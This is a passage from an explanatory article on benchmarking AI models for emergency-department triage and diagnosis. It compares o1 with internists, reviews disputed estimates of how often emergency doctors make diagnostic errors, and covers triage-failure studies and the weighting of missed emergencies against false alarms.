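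Other research suggests the problem is common. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that a single stigmatizing sentence in a note shifted the decisions of all nine models tested, often towards less aggressive care. Human triage has similar faults. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff misjudged the urgency of about a third of the sickest patients. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to get too low a rating.

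ER-Reason's ordinary accuracy score can't reveal this kind of error, because the benchmark includes only one version of each patient's case. Also, if a nurse took a frequent visitor less seriously, the acuity label would reflect her judgement, and a model that repeated it would be scored as correct.

### What a hospital can test for itself

Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so no patient data has to leave the hospital. Before buying a model, a hospital could do the same by running it on last year's patients, in their real proportions, and measuring how accuracy changes when the record stops at triage, after the first blood tests or just before discharge. It could also copy Jarrett's method by taking patients whose outcomes are known, changing one detail and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

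Some of the problems it found would be easy to fix. If the model gave sick patients lower priority because of their number of past visits, the hospital could remove that number from the input or choose another model. Removing every sensitive detail would be a mistake, though, since a psychiatric history can point to an overdose and recent injections can point to an infected heart valve. The hospital would also have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model, which may happen without notice.

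Rare conditions are a harder problem. Suppose that a hospital wanted to show that a model catches at least 99% of heart attacks, the standard for the best chest-pain pathways. A model that caught exactly 99% would still have about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The hospital would therefore need about 300 heart attacks without a miss to be reasonably confident. If roughly one in twenty chest-pain patients has an acute coronary syndrome, it would need the records of about 6,000 patients with chest pain, and more if it counted only heart attacks. A large department could collect that many. A single hospital might wait decades for enough aortic dissections, so hospitals would have to pool their results for those.

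Old records also contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered. If a model asked for Baker's second troponin on his first visit, the records could not supply the result, because nobody took the sample. They would not show his heart attack either if the ambulance had taken him to a different hospital. A team can invent the missing result, as Nori and colleagues did, or study new patients as they arrive. According to 박, Microsoft has begun such a study with Beth Israel Deaconess, in the hospital's emergency department and on its wards.

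## Do models diagnose emergency patients better than doctors?

To judge whether a model's accuracy on its old records is good enough, a hospital needs to know how often doctors are right about the same patients. In the best-known comparison on real emergency records, OpenAI's o1 model named the correct diagnosis more often than two experienced doctors who read the same notes. The doctors were not emergency physicians and did not meet the patients, and the study did not measure whether the model's answers would have prevented harm.

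### Seventy-six patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published the comparison in *Science* in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), describes the method in more detail. The researchers randomly chose 80 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center during a two-week period and were admitted to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The published results cover 76 of them.

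For each patient, the researchers collected the text that staff had written by three points in the visit. At triage, this was mainly a nurse's note with the complaint, vital signs, urgency rating and a presumptive diagnosis. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, the text also included a history, an examination, the doctor's reasoning, laboratory results and imaging reports. Admission added a note from the ward or intensive care team, with that team's assessment and plan.

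At each point, o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending internists (fully qualified specialists in internal medicine) each wrote a differential diagnosis of up to five conditions. Two other internists read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then graded every list from 0 to 5, giving a 5 if it contained the exact diagnosis and a 4 if it contained something very close. Both scores counted as correct.

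The graders did not know who had written each list. To hide differences in style, software had converted all the answers into plain ranked lists and spelled out the abbreviations. When asked to guess whether a person or a model had written a list, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (56–77%) | 55.3% (44–66%) | 50.0% (39–61%) |
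| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% (61–81%) | 61.8% (51–72%) | 52.6% (42–63%) |
| Admission | 81.6% (71–89%) | 78.9% (69–87%) | 69.7% (59–79%) |

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals calculated from the scores and the number of patients. The ranges overlap considerably, but all the scores come from the same patients, so a direct comparison can detect smaller differences than the ranges suggest. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages and none at admission.

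At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, and the two internists diagnosed 42 and 38. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, o1 diagnosed eight more patients correctly than the better internist, who diagnosed seven more than the other. The intervals account for chance in which patients arrived during those two weeks, but not in which doctors took part. With a different pair of doctors, the model's lead could easily have been much larger or much smaller.

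These scores can't be compared with the 45% that GPT-5.2 Thinking reached on ER-Reason. A list of five diagnoses gives a model more chances to be right than a single answer, and the graders accepted near matches. The reference diagnosis was also better, because it drew on what doctors learned after the patient left the emergency department.

### Were the cases real?

Molina and colleagues, who built ER-Reason, describe the study as showing strong performance on curated cases and not on real-world documentation. That is true of five of its six experiments. The sixth used text taken directly from hospital records, which Molina and colleagues call "real-world ER clinical notes" elsewhere in their paper. The mistake is a little surprising because Adam Rodman and Liam McCoy co-wrote both papers.

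The curated experiments used o1-preview, an early release of the model. On 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 70.7% to 84.8%) and had it first in 52%. Its score was not significantly lower on cases published after its training data ended, so memorized answers probably don't explain the result. On six diagnostic cases never released publicly, its median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using ordinary reference material. With only six cases, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

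The paper's abstract mentions a baseline of hundreds of physicians. Those physicians answered curated cases, many of them in earlier studies, while the baseline in the emergency experiment was only the two internists. The word "superhuman" appears in the title and abstract of the 2024 version but not in those of the *Science* version.

### Second opinions from the next department

News coverage focused mostly on the triage result. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported 67% for the model and 55% for physicians, although 55% was the better internist's score alone. The day after publication, Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, replied in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the model could not have beaten emergency doctors because the study had not tested any. NPR and TechCrunch later changed their headlines.

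Emergency doctors have far more practice than internists at forming a differential diagnosis from a few lines of text. Panthagani points out that the model outperformed the internists at the two stages emergency doctors usually handle, but not at admission, where internists take over. We would expect this pattern if the internists were working outside their specialty at triage, or if everyone's answers converged as the notes filled up with other doctors' conclusions, so it does not show how emergency doctors would have done.

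One study compared language models directly with emergency specialists, but its cases were too easy to show a clear difference between them. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* (2025), the expert physicians diagnosed 92% of the cases correctly, and three ChatGPT models scored between 97% and 99%. The paper finds no clear evidence that the models are better at diagnosis.

The doctors who treated the 76 patients in Boston would have been the most useful comparison, but nobody graded their diagnoses. By the time of admission, the test material included the admitting team's assessment, so o1's 82% partly reflects how well it could use a diagnosis that someone else had already made. The internists had the same help, so comparing them with o1 is fair, but both were giving second opinions.

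The model and the internists also had only what the staff had written down, which suits a language model better than a doctor. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians also rely on what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. Rodman, interviewed in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), mentions hearing the hesitation in patients' voices and says that models are very good at combining information that a physician has already curated.

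All the patients came from a single academic hospital, and the paper does not break down the model's mistakes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield says the errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English, or those with unusual symptoms. The model missed only 25 diagnoses at triage, too few to reveal most such patterns, so checking for them would take a much larger study.

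The model's age is a weaker objection. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and newer models had replaced it well before the paper appeared, so the study probably understates what models can do now. A current model would very likely beat the same two internists by a wider margin, but that would not show how it compares with an emergency doctor who has examined the patient.

### Naming the disease or excluding the danger

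Testing emergency doctors on the same task would not have been entirely fair either. Panthagani explains that an emergency doctor limited to listing five causes of chest pain will choose rare but deadly conditions over common, nonfatal ones. That list would score badly if the patient had acid reflux, even though the doctor had done what the job requires. This would lower scores less among the Boston patients than among patients in an ordinary waiting room, because the hospital had judged all the Boston patients ill enough to admit.

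Panthagani would rather know how often a model misses a deadly diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues came close to measuring this in one of the curated experiments. They used 18 teaching cases for which doctors had already agreed on the diagnoses that nobody should miss, and counted how many of these o1-preview listed from the triage information alone. It listed a median of 92% per case, but 62% or fewer in a quarter of the cases. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents (doctors still in specialist training).

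On the same set of teaching cases, graders gave full marks for written reasoning to 78 of 80 answers from o1-preview and 28 of 80 from attending physicians. The model had a large lead in presenting a diagnosis but no detectable lead in identifying dangerous conditions. Eighteen cases are too few to rule out a real advantage, and if the doctors already listed most of the dangerous conditions, the model had little room to do better. Still, the 67% figure does not show that o1 would miss fewer emergencies.

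We can't answer that question from the Boston patients, because the sample left out everyone the department sent home. Baker would not have qualified on the evening a doctor discharged him with an undetected heart attack. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and accept that emergency decisions often concern triage, disposition and immediate treatment more than diagnostic accuracy.

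### How often are emergency doctors wrong?

A model has more room to help if doctors often make mistakes. The most widely quoted estimate comes from *Diagnostic errors in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), a review of 279 studies for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The review estimates that 5.7% of emergency patients receive a wrong diagnosis, 2.0% suffer harm as a result, and 0.3% suffer permanent disability or death. For an average department with 25,000 visits a year, according to MDedge's *Emergency physicians take issue with AHRQ errors report*, this would mean about 1,400 errors and 75 serious harms, including 50 deaths. Nationwide, it would mean about 250,000 deaths a year.

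Nine emergency medicine organizations disputed these numbers in EMRA's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). They pointed out that the 5.7% is a weighted average of two studies from outside the United States. A study of unplanned return visits to a hospital in the Canary Islands gave 4.1%. A Swiss study, which compared the emergency diagnosis of admitted patients with their final diagnosis, gave 12.3%. Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011, and Switzerland still had none in 2022.

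They also objected to counting every change of diagnosis as an error, since a doctor may rightly record only "chest pain" after ruling out the dangerous causes. Counting such changes as errors lowers doctors' scores, and ER-Reason's symptom-level labels create the same problem for models.

The estimate of deaths is based largely on a Canadian study of 503 patients, one of whom died after a delayed diagnosis. According to ACEP Now (2023), that patient had chest pain and had already been sent to cardiology. One death in 503 is 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.005% to 1.1%. Across 130 million visits, that interval corresponds to between 6,500 and 1.4 million deaths.

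In a letter that Freeman quotes in *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the review team replied that it had not relied on the Canadian death alone, but had checked the 0.2% against a second study and autopsy findings. These checks make a figure of that size more believable, but they don't make it precise. Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) also told emergency doctors that the error rate was similar to that in other parts of medicine, and that keeping it so low in such a difficult setting was a credit to their skill.

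More recent American data give a firmer estimate for a narrower group. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) examined 302,837 emergency admissions of people aged 65 and over for ten dangerous conditions, including heart attack, stroke and pulmonary embolism. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days. About 1.2% of similar people visit an emergency department and go home in any nine-day period, so the researchers subtracted these unrelated visits and estimated that 3.2% of cases involved potential diagnostic errors. The rate ranged from 2.1% for bleeding inside the skull to 15.6% for an abscess near the spinal cord.

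Insurance records do not show whether the doctor could have made the diagnosis on the earlier visit. They also miss patients who died at home without a diagnosis. In their main analysis, Lin and colleagues excluded visits on the day of admission or the day before to avoid counting transfers between hospitals, so Baker's return the same night would not appear in it. The results changed little when they excluded only recorded transfers.

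Disagreements about the diagnosis are more common among patients admitted from the emergency department. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 patients in Fribourg, Switzerland, from the emergency department to the internal medicine wards. In 10.1% of them, the emergency diagnosis was wrong or missed what the ward doctors found. Reviewers did not count conditions that nobody could reasonably have identified in the emergency department. Ackfeld and colleagues call these cases discrepancies rather than errors, partly because the ward's diagnosis can also be wrong.

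After reading the emergency doctor's evaluation, the better internist in Boston missed the final diagnosis in 38% of patients and o1 missed it in 28%. In Fribourg, where residents saw the patients and discussed each one with a senior physician, the emergency diagnosis was judged a failure in 10%. The patients were broadly similar, but the grading rules differed. The Boston graders required a close match and counted a miss even when nobody could yet have reached the diagnosis. The comparison therefore can't show that the treating doctors in Boston did better than o1, though it does show why two internists reading the notes are a poor substitute for those doctors.

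### A better score and less harm

A model can reduce harm even if it is worse than doctors at diagnosis. Suppose that 1,000 people with a pulmonary embolism come to emergency departments and doctors send 40 of them home undiagnosed, close to the 4.0% that Lin and colleagues estimate. A model that missed 100 of the 1,000 would do worse than the doctors. But if it flagged 25 of the 40 patients the doctors missed, and the doctors investigated its warnings and stayed just as careful when it gave none, only 15 would go home undiagnosed.

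The warnings would also lead to more testing. If those 1,000 patients were among 50,000 with similar symptoms, and the model wrongly flagged 5% of the others, doctors would have to investigate 2,450 extra patients to find 25 clots. Many would need a scan with radiation and injected dye, and other patients would wait longer for the scanner. Lin and colleagues warn that pursuing perfect accuracy can cause harm, and cite earlier studies that treated a miss rate below 2% as acceptable for heart attack and pulmonary embolism.

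A second opinion adds more when the model and the doctor make different mistakes, and total scores don't show whether they do. At triage in Boston, o1 diagnosed 51 of 76 patients correctly and the better internist 42. o1 may have been right about all 42 of those patients and nine more. But the totals would be the same if o1 recognized 34 diagnoses that the internist missed and missed 25 that the internist recognized. In that case, at least one of them would be right about every patient, but a hospital that replaced the internist with o1 would lose 25 correct diagnoses.

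A correct diagnosis on a model's list may not change the patient's care either. The treating doctor may have already thought of it, or the model may also suggest unnecessary tests. In the paper's most quoted result, o1-preview had a median score of 89% on five cases about what to do next for a patient, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary resources. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a physician's critique, objects that the scoring rewarded long answers, because it gave points for useful items and deducted none for excessive or wrong tests. Length can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 was scored the same way and got only 42%. But a patient would have to undergo the unnecessary tests that the scoring didn't penalize.

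Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which follow new patients as they receive care, and want hospitals to monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy. Such trials can also show whether doctors act on the model's good suggestions and reject its bad ones. In NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), carried by Michigan Public, Arjun Manrai, another senior author, said the findings do not support replacing doctors, despite what some companies may say. Rodman told Narang that the most obvious use for the technology is to look for signs that doctors are going wrong and warn them before they make an error.

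## Which errors harm patients, and why can average accuracy hide them?

Whether a model adds to harm in an emergency department depends on which patients it misdiagnoses, as well as how many. Suppose two models diagnose the same 1,000 patients, and each gets 900 right. Model C makes 100 mistakes about minor conditions, such as diagnosing a viral sore throat as bacterial. Model D makes 60 mistakes of that kind, but also misses 25 heart attacks and 15 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

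To compare the harm, we have to give each kind of error a severity. We'll count a minor mix-up as 1 unit of harm, and assume that a missed heart attack does 100 units on average and missed sepsis 200.

| | Severity | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor condition misdiagnosed | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Heart attack missed | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Sepsis missed | 200 | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 90% |
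| Expected harm per patient | | 0.1 | 5.56 |

The last row is the sum of each error's frequency times its severity:

Model C: 0.100 × 1 = 0.1

Model D: 0.060 × 1 + 0.025 × 100 + 0.015 × 200 = 5.56

Model D does about 56 times as much harm. The severities are invented, but Model D would still do six times as much harm if a missed heart attack were only 10 times as bad as a minor mix-up and missed sepsis only 20 times as bad. The choice of severities matters more when one model misses fewer emergencies and the other raises fewer false alarms. The sum also treats errors as independent, although one mistake early in a visit can lead to others.

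Another approach is to keep dangerous errors out of the average. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends flagging safety-critical errors separately, so that high scores elsewhere cannot cancel them. This avoids having to decide how many correctly diagnosed sore throats make up for one missed heart attack. But any model used on enough patients will eventually miss an emergency, so a hospital would still have to decide how many misses it could accept.

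### Four dissections in 4,000 visits

A benchmark can only reveal missed emergencies if it contains enough of them. If a model misses a share p of all patients with some condition, its chance of catching every one of n cases in a benchmark is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For a miss rate of 1%, this gives the 300 heart attacks calculated earlier. ER-Reason has about 4,000 visits in total, so the bound for a condition depends on how common the condition is. The frequencies below are illustrative.

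| Frequency of the condition | Cases in 4,000 visits | Highest miss rate consistent with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 visits | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 53% |

(For four cases, 3/n would give 75%. The approximation is poor for such small numbers, so the table uses the exact formula.)

If one emergency visit in 1,000 were an aortic dissection, a benchmark of 4,000 visits would include about four. A model could recognize all four and still miss half of the dissections it saw later, because four cases are too few to estimate its miss rate precisely. The benchmark would measure overall accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points, but missing all four dissections would lower that accuracy by only 0.1 points, too little to notice when comparing models. Even the estimate that it could miss up to about half assumes that future cases resemble those in the benchmark.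 If all four patients had sudden ripping pain, their cases would be a poor guide to whether the model can recognize a dissection that starts with leg weakness.

### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known warning about AI triage is also based on a small number of emergencies. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public. Its users are often at home, deciding whether to go to hospital, and no clinician checks the advice.

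In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health with 60 written cases. They ran each case in 16 versions, for a total of 960 answers, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. Each time, the service had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

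In cases with a single correct triage level, ChatGPT Health chose it about 66% of the time. It was right in 93% of answers for patients who should see a doctor within weeks, but in only 35% for people who could stay at home and 48% for emergencies. In the other 52% of emergency answers (33 of 64), it told patients who needed the emergency department to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

All 64 answers came from four cases, which covered two conditions, each with and without test results. The conditions were a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 answers (88%) and the diabetic patient in 5 of 32 (16%). The 52% is therefore an average of two very different rates, and a third condition could have raised or lowered it substantially. Ramaswamy and colleagues found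 no under-triage in a further 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection.

The service's explanations suggest where it went wrong with the asthma patient. They mentioned his slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but then gave his ability to speak in full sentences as a reason for less urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the service handles textbook emergencies correctly but fails when the danger lies in how an illness will develop. Two conditions are too few to establish this, but the weakness is plausible and would be serious, since an early heart attack like Baker's is dangerous for the same reason.

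When a man described suicidal thoughts, the service displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 answers, but the banner appeared in none of the 16 answers after the researchers added normal blood test results to the same description. A triage score would not have shown this failure, because the recommended level of care was acceptable in all 32 answers.

### Did the test format cause the failures?

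OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, according to Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners. The test was indeed unusual in that it required a single letter as the answer and forbade clarifying questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of those conditions in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied whether the case kept its original wording or sounded like a patient's message, and whether the model answered with a letter or in its own words. Two language models then assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

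| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

With the original wording, changing the answer format barely affected accuracy but doubled the under-triage of emergencies, an increase that accuracy alone would not have shown.

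The 50% figure makes the free answers look more alarming than they were. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". None of the free answers on the four emergencies was rated less urgent than that.

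In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers claimed that the answer format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. For instance, they found that GPT-5.2 sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The effect reversed with the original study's cases, and they narrowed the claim. They also acknowledge that the format may change a model's advice, so their experiment cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

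Given the reply, the 52% can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT Health fails real users. But the reply doesn't show that the service is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it in their region, where it was unavailable. When the asthma case included test results and required a letter as the answer, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 answers. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the same patient in 13 of 16 versions, including the one given to the other models. The format of that version was the same for all of them, so it can't explain the difference.

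The remaining disagreement is medical. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for these patients. The doctor who co-wrote the reply and reviewed answers for it did not accept that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. If that doctor is right, 28 of the 33 failures should not have been counted.

For some conditions, waiting until later the same day for care can be fatal. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test based on Nigerian primary care, the small model Llama 3.1 8B referred all 100 emergency patients for further care, but 77 of those referrals were for the same day instead of immediately. The model would still get a perfect safety score if the only error counted was sending a patient home.

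### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

The four-level scale is more informative when a study includes more patients and counts errors in each direction separately. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined 914 cases from five public collections. Twenty emergency physicians rated most of the cases, with five physicians rating each one. Three of the 12 models compare as follows on the 527 cases with one clear answer.

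| Model | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage | Cost per 100 cases, if under-triage counts 7 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 121 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5-mini gives advice that is not urgent enough (under-triage) more than six times as often. The last column is a calculation from the published rates, using a ratio that another benchmark takes from triage research. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks above the more accurate Claude Opus 4.7 if an under-triage is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an over-triage, and most emergency doctors would surely accept that it is.

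The calculation is still crude. It gives the same weight to sending home a patient with a heart attack as to suggesting an appointment in weeks for a patient who needed one in two days. Emergencies also make up half of these cases, a far larger share than among people who ask a chatbot about their health.

Under-triage rose for all 12 models when they replied in ordinary prose. It rose from 2.5% to 16.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 7.1% to 25.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. In emergencies, the replies often began with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and mentioned the emergency department only further down. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because a language model again had to convert each reply into a triage level. But a frightened person may also stop reading after the first paragraph and miss the mention of the emergency department.

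Newer models' errors still need to be counted separately. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, 88.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers recommended an acceptable level of care. It under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 8% of the high-risk ones. The 8% is four answers out of 50, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

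### A safety benchmark that checked its own labels

Scoring danger directly works only if the benchmark correctly identifies which patients are in danger. Cortico, the company behind MedSafe-Dx, found that its first rule often failed to. The rule used one danger rating per condition, so it treated anaemia as harmless even in a patient with black stools who was taking a blood thinner, a combination that suggests internal bleeding.

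Cortico compared the rule with a new set of reference answers for 150 cases. The rule was wrong on 37 of the 142 cases that the reference answers could settle. The benchmark's old score was meant to measure safety, and it gave the models its heaviest penalty, for missing a dangerous condition, 156 times. Only 57% of those penalized answers were unsafe according to the reference answers, and 43% of the answers that were unsafe by the same standard received no penalty.

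The revised rules take account of each patient's symptoms and set aside unclear cases. In October 2026, Cortico published results for 20 models on 900 synthetic patients, each with a summary like one a general practitioner might write. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 point for either an unnecessary escalation or a warning that names the wrong danger. A perfect final score is 100.

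| Model | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases escalated | Average accuracy across the two groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 85% | 73.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 84% | 19.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 23.1% | 80% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% | 79% | 60.9 |

The accuracy column shows the share of decisions about whether to escalate that were correct, calculated from the two error rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 is nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5, but it misses about eight times as many serious cases. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick were the top two models on an older leaderboard that used a rule related to the first one, but they are 49 points apart under the revised rules.

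Every model except the Llama models caught all the heart attacks and pulmonary embolisms. But the test included only 25 pulmonary embolisms, so a model that caught them all could still have a true miss rate of up to 11%.

The new labels have weaknesses too. The two AI models that wrote the reference answers used to check the labels rank second and fourth on the leaderboard, and Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks first, helped draft the rules. Cortico, which also sells clinical software, flags all three models, and clinicians are still checking the ratings. In the audit, 27.0% of model answers were unsafe on the kinds of cases that the new rules set aside, compared with 14.8% on the kinds they kept, so the published miss rates are probably too low for difficult patients. The 49 conditions that the synthetic patients can have also don't include sepsis or aortic dissection.

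### Harm by omission

A model can also recognize the danger but omit something the patient needs. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both harmful recommendations and failures to recommend appropriate actions. They based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much harm a patient could suffer if a doctor took an inappropriate action or omitted an appropriate one.

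In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue it. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose slowly, with other drugs to reduce any reaction.

Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system was therefore safer than inaction, but that is a low standard because a patient without the model would usually have a doctor.

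Omissions make up a large share of the errors, which limits what diagnosis scores show, because ER-Reason cannot penalize a model for failing to recommend a test such as Baker's second troponin.

Wu and colleagues' grading probably overstates the problem somewhat, because it was strict about steps that an answer implied but did not state. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide unprompted. The cases were mostly low-urgency outpatient questions, so the percentages do not apply to an emergency department. In the overall score, mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because they produced stable rankings, and nobody has shown that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

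### The cost of caution

A model can reduce its misses by escalating more patients, but the number of unnecessary escalations this adds depends on how many harmless cases it is given. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious condition, and two models perform there as they did on MedSafe-Dx.

| | Serious cases missed | Unnecessary escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 | 271 |
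| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.0 | 166 |

Claude Opus 5.5 would catch between two and three more serious cases per 1,000 patients than Claude Haiku 4.5, but it would also make about 106 more unnecessary escalations, or roughly 40 for each extra case caught. MedSafe-Dx counts one missed serious case as equal to seven unnecessary escalations, so by that ratio Haiku would be the better choice, although Opus ranks higher on the leaderboard. The order reverses because the benchmark gives serious cases as a group the same weight as harmless ones, while the clinic has 49 harmless patients for each serious one.

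Whether 40 escalations are too many depends on what they involve. Forty extra blood tests may be justified to find one heart attack, but 40 urgent referrals to a full emergency department may not be. Linzmayer and colleagues name crowding and misallocated resources as drawbacks of over-triage, but their benchmark doesn't measure either. Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider only medical harm to the patient in the case.

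A crowded department can cause the errors that cautious triage is meant to prevent. Baker's doctor sent him home after one troponin test partly because the department was full. If a model's false alarms had filled the beds with people who had acid reflux, they would have harmed Baker too, and a benchmark that scores patients one at a time would not have counted that harm.

### When should a model admit that it doesn't know?

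Some errors would do less harm if the answer came with a warning that it might be wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

A model's confidence can help identify its errors only if it is lower for the patients the model gets wrong. Calibration on average doesn't guarantee this. If Models C and D from the start of this section gave every answer with 90% confidence, both would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that confidence to find Model D's missed heart attacks, because it would be the same for every patient.

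A model should abstain, which here means handing the decision to a person, when a wrong answer would on average cost more than the handover. It should answer only if

chance of being wrong < cost of handing over / harm of a wrong answer

Suppose we count asking a doctor as 1 unit of harm and missing a heart attack as 100. The model should then rule out a heart attack without asking one only if its chance of being wrong is below 1%. If it is choosing between two minor conditions and a mistake also counts as 1 unit, it may as well give its best guess. A single confidence threshold for all diagnoses would therefore be too strict for minor conditions or too loose for heart attacks.

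Current chatbots' confidence ratings are too coarse for a hospital to rely on having staff review only low-confidence answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged, so such a review would have caught none of those errors.

Models also recommend action when more information is needed first. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that a system was overconfident about 51 patients. In 42 of those cases it recommended action too early, for example by relying on old information without checking that it was still correct.

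Models sometimes express doubt when the test allows it. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of the free-text answers made the level of urgency depend on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a question. Models can't do either when a test accepts only a single letter, or when ER-Reason requires a single diagnosis code.

Linzmayer and colleagues studied 217 cases where the emergency physicians disagreed. When the researchers ran each case five times, the models' answers varied less than the physicians' did. GPT-5.4 could explain the disagreement well when given the physicians' ratings. A reviewing physician rated its explanation of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20 cases checked, but agreed with its final choice in only 10. The reviewer agreed with the panel's middle rating in only six, so some of these cases may have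 no single right answer.

Answering "I don't know" is safe for an emergency patient only if the answer includes a next step, such as sending Allen home or keeping Baker for his second test.

### A threshold for using a tool

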